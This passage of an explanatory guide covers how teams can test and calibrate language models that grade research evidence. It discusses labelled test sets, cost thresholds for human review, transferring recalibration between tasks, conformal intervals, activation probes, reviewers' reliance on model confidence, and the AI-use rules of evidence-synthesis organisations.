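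The tests also used different answer keys and models. Human reviewers who had read the studies set the ratings in the full-text tests, whereas an automated score supplied most of the grades for bare claims. Most of the full-text tests used large commercial systems, while the bare-claim test used only open models. The better results can't be credited to the text alone until someone gives the same models the same studies in stages: first the claim, then the claim with the rubric, then the abstract and finally the full article.

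The staged test would also be a good setting for probes. The studies of human agreement compare ratings without examining activations, so they cannot show whether a model that gave a flawed study a good rating had represented the flaw internally. With an open model, researchers could train a probe to predict human ratings of full articles from the model's activations, then compare it with the model's stated rating and with a classifier that uses only the article's words. The comparison should also include the RoB 2 algorithm, since it already improves some overall ratings using only the model's own answers.

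## Using a model to judge evidence: checks, thresholds and human review

A model that agrees with human reviewers in one published test may not agree with them on other documents, with another prompt or with a different mix of grades. A team that wants to use a model to grade evidence or filter out weak studies therefore has to test it on the team's own material. Most of the work is collecting labelled cases. Quick comparisons against those cases often show whether the model is reliable enough to use, without the need to train a probe.

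### Collecting labelled cases

The labelled cases should come from the work the model will do, with the same kind of text and the same rubric and prompt. A test on abstracts is a poor guide if the model will read full trial reports. Two people should grade each case without seeing the model's grade, because their agreement indicates how much agreement the team can expect from a model.

Random samples contain few cases with rare grades. In Tayebi Arasteh's test set, 2.5% of the claims had the grade "high", so a random sample of 200 would contain about five. The team can add cases with rare grades from older reviews, but it then has to weight the results to match the usual proportions of grades. Otherwise the accuracy and calibration figures will reflect a mix of cases that doesn't occur in practice.

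The team should use some of the cases to choose a prompt and fit corrections, and keep the others for a final test. All claims from one study should go in the same group, because otherwise a classifier could do well on the test just by recognising the study.

### Comparing the grades with simple baselines

The stated grades should at least be more accurate than a program that always gives the most common grade. Tayebi Arasteh's flag for weak evidence, for example, was less accurate than flagging every claim. If one grade covers nearly all the cases, accuracy is not very informative, and the team should use kappa or rank correlation instead.

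The next baseline is a text classifier that counts words and is trained on the team's own labels. Training on these labels gives the classifier an advantage, but the comparison is fair because the team only has to choose the better tool. If the classifier is very accurate, the labels may follow the wording of the documents, and a good result for the model may not carry over to documents written differently. For pairs of answers, Mukherjee and Sitaram's surface-confound score gives a similar warning about length.

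If the model's overall grades fail these checks, the team can ask it narrower questions and combine the answers using a published rule, just as the RoB 2 algorithm combines answers about risk of bias.

### When a case can skip human review

Suppose a human review costs 1 and accepting a wrong grade costs 10. If a grade has probability p of being right, accepting it without review costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.90. In general, with a review cost R and an error cost C, a case should skip review only if

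p > 1 − R / C

Here p has to be the share of grades that are actually correct. If a judge states 93% confidence but is right 70% of the time, like Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster, accepting its grades costs an average of 10 × 0.30 = 3 per item, three times as much as review.

The table shows an invented set of 1,000 grades from an overconfident model.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Share correct | Cost of accepting them | Cost of reviewing them |
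|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 400 | 94% | 240 | 400 |
| 93% | 400 | 70% | 1,200 | 400 |
| 60% | 200 | 40% | 1,200 | 200 |

Reviewing everything costs 1,000. Accepting every grade the model states with more than 90% confidence costs 240 + 1,200 + 200 = 1,640, which is more than using no model at all. If the team instead uses the share of grades that were actually correct at each stated confidence, it accepts only those stated at 97%, and the total cost is 840.

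This saving depends on discrimination as well as calibration. If the model had stated 93% for all 1,000 cases, recalibration would change every number to 73.6%, and every case would go to review. Even with some discrimination, filtering by confidence can discard many correct answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence is well calibrated, but lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

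The team also needs enough labelled cases above its threshold. If accepted grades were right exactly 90% of the time, the chance of 29 correct ones in a row would be just under 5%. The team therefore needs at least about 29 accepted cases, all graded correctly, to support a claim of more than 90% accuracy. If one grade is wrong, it needs 46.

### Reusing a correction on a new task

Labels are expensive, so a team may want to reuse a correction fitted on an earlier task. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab published an audit of this practice. Thirteen judges scored answers from two small models in eight areas, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and computer code, with 40 questions per area. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and stated the probability that the response was correct. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 questions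 from one area and tested them on 24 from another, in a total of 1,176 transfers between areas.

They compared Platt scaling with *temperature scaling*, which has only one constant, T:

corrected probability = σ(logit(s) / T), where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

If T is 3, a stated 95% becomes 73% and 5% becomes 27%, while 50% stays the same. The table covers the main 448 transfers, with eight open judges of up to 7 billion parameters. The Brier scores combine the published average before correction with the published average changes. The last column is the share of transfers in which the correction worsened the Brier score.

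| Correction | Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another area | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another area | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other areas | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 questions from the new area | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 questions from the new area | 0.243 | 9% |

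Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its second constant shifts all the probabilities towards the share of correct answers in the old area, and that share may be very different in the new area. In 20.3% of the fits, the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability, regardless of the judge's number.

The best result in the table is less impressive than it looks, because stating 50% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.25. Temperature scaling therefore mostly helped by making extreme probabilities less extreme. It cannot change the judges' average AUROC, which was only 0.611.

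Reusing a correction fitted on another area did more harm when the judge was better to begin with. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reused Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting the scaling on 16 questions from the new area instead improved the average to 0.180 and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. One judge can't establish a trend, but this shows that a few labelled questions from the new area can help even when a team has only a model's outputs.

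A small *accuracy gap*, the difference between the shares of correct answers in the two areas, doesn't guarantee that the correction can be reused. In a simple example from Afrin and Shihab, a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. Both numbers are accurate in the old area, but in the new area 75% of the low-scored answers are correct and only 25% of the high-scored ones. Half of all answers are correct in both areas, so the gap is zero, yet every stated probability in the new area is off by 50 points.

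In the experiments, the gap correlated at 0.25 with the damage from Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and at only 0.09 for answers from the other small model. The judge's own Brier score on 16 labelled questions from the new area predicted the damage more reliably.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the gap into a test that rejects a correction when its calibration error must be above a chosen limit. The test can show that a correction fails, but not that it is safe. It rejected no corrections at the audit's sample sizes. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it caught 12.8% of the corrections with a calibration error above 0.10. Sixteen labels are therefore more useful for fitting a new correction than for testing an existing one.

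Recalibrating without new labels did not work either. The researchers gave more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones, but the areas shared so little vocabulary that all the weights were nearly equal. They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases without assumptions about how the judge's score relates to correctness on that task.

Recalibration can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, a Platt correction fitted on the other areas cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728. A team should therefore compare the total decision cost before and after recalibration on its own test cases.

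The audit's samples were small, which makes any single transfer unreliable. Its judges also had a reference answer to compare with, which a model grading evidence usually lacks, so a correction may transfer even less well to that task.

### Intervals instead of single ratings

A judge's rating can also come with a range. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied *conformal prediction*, which uses a judge's past errors to build intervals that should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time. In its simplest form, it measures the error |ŷ − y| between the judge's rating ŷ and the human rating y for n labelled cases. For 90% coverage, it takes the error q at position 0.9(n + 1) in the sorted list, rounded up, and gives each new case the interval

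[ŷ − q, ŷ + q]

With 99 labelled cases, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 0.8 and the judge rates a new text 3.4, the interval runs from 2.6 to 4.2 and contains the whole-number ratings 3 and 4. A team could send a case to a reviewer whenever its interval contains more than one whole-number rating.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine more elaborate versions, most of which make the interval wider for some texts than for others. They used the token probabilities of the possible ratings, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini provides even though its activations are private. They recommend one version as the best balance of width and coverage. When they applied it to GPT-4o mini's ratings of summaries, 90.9% of the intervals for factual consistency contained the human rating, and the average width was 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence, 89.6% contained the human rating, but the average width was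 2.62, so the intervals ruled out few ratings.

On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 cases each, coverage was only 84–86%. Extending the intervals to the nearest possible rating raised it to 87–90%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples caused the shortfall. In theory, however, average coverage should reach 90% with any number of labelled cases, so the more elaborate version may also have violated a condition of the guarantee. Measuring coverage on separate cases is safer than relying on the guarantee.

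The interval's midpoint was often a better rating than the judge's own. For coherence, the midpoint had a mean squared error of 0.791, compared with 1.643 for the average weighted by token probabilities. The rank correlation with human ratings hardly changed (0.512 against 0.514), so the improvement came from recalibration rather than better judgement.

The guarantee requires new cases to be *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had all been shuffled together. A new medical field, a different type of study or a change in how the model runs can break this condition. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the sampling temperature and numerical precision of eight models after calibration. They found that tests with fixed settings could substantially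 overstate the coverage users would get.

Coverage is also an average, so it can be 90% overall and much lower for the difficult studies that matter most. The width of the set of possible ratings still helps to find those studies. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), wider sets consistently went with larger errors in 13 of 16 combinations of judge and criterion. *CS-WCP* (2026) recommends treating a large set as an abstention, and warns that good coverage doesn't show that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

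### Adding a probe, or working without one

A probe is worth adding only if it gives a lower total loss on new cases than both the recalibrated stated confidence and the text classifier, with all three fitted on the same labels. The new cases should come from a later period or a new topic, where probes often lose accuracy.

Better-calibrated confidence is not always better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on judge models, and the probes gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the judges' stated confidence did. Those verdicts were also right more often. But on JudgeBench, the probes were hardly better than stated confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, so a team could get much the same effect by raising its threshold for stated confidence.

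With a closed model, the team can't train a probe on the activations, but the rest of the procedure still works. The team can recalibrate the stated confidence, build conformal intervals from the stated ratings and, if the service returns token probabilities, use them to separate tied grades. It can also ask for the same grade several times and use the level of agreement. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 samples and got the best results with 10. Alternatively, the team could train a probe on an open model that reads the same documents.

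The provider of a closed model may change it without notice. The team should use a fixed version where possible and repeat the test after every update. It should also keep reviewing a random sample of the accepted cases. If reviewers see only doubtful cases, nobody will notice when errors become more common among the grades stated with high confidence.

### How readers respond to confidence and explanations

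The cost calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If a reviewer who sees the model's grade catches only half of its mistakes, reviewing a grade that has a 70% chance of being right costs 1 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5 on average, not much less than the average cost of 3 for accepting the grade without review.

People are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

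| AUROC | Token-based confidence | Readers of the usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Readers did respond to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which this wording matched the token-based confidence, readers' estimates improved in calibration and discrimination, but their own answers became no more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects and could do little with a warning except doubt the answer. A trained reviewer can go back to the study, so warnings may be more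 useful in evidence grading, but this experiment didn't test that.

Later studies suggest that showing people a model's uncertainty does not always make them more cautious towards it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one form of uncertainty display raised people's average confidence in the AI from a baseline of 3.24 to 3.52 on a five-point scale, and lowered their confidence in their own answers from 4.28 to 4.09. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions, but they were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

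Telling people about a model's past errors helps, but not always enough. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a model had argued for a false position four times in a row. It still persuaded those who had been unsure of their own answer 61% of the time. It persuaded those who had been very confident 21% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that more confident people were less likely to adopt the AI's answer. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by 42%, though this exploratory analysis had only 27 participants.

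These results support having reviewers write down their own grade before they see the model's. None of the studies tested this with people who grade evidence professionally, so a team should measure how many of the model's errors its reviewers catch. It should also follow Zhang and colleagues' advice not to present a high stated confidence as a probability unless someone has validated it for that task and setting.

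### What evidence-synthesis organisations require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, whose systematic reviews cover health, social policy and the environment, have agreed on common rules for using AI. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the AI's work.

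Authors have to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which explicitly includes risk-of-bias assessments, GRADE ratings and text that summarises the strength of the evidence. They should give the system's name, version and date of use, its purpose and limitations, and any interests they have in it. They should also explain how they validated the system for that review and, where practical, publish their prompts, outputs and code.

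Authors should make these decisions in the review's protocol, before the work begins. They can justify their choices by citing an existing evaluation if its subject and data are similar to theirs, and may need to run a pilot if they are unsure. The labelled test set and cost comparison described above would provide much of this justification.

In their statement, Flemyng and colleagues ask review authors to consider who will use the review and for what, how much error is acceptable and how they could reduce the risks. They set no minimum accuracy or agreement with human reviewers. They add that AI may improve the quality of some reviews. In rapid reviews, for example, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that using AI as a second reviewer alongside that person could reduce this risk.
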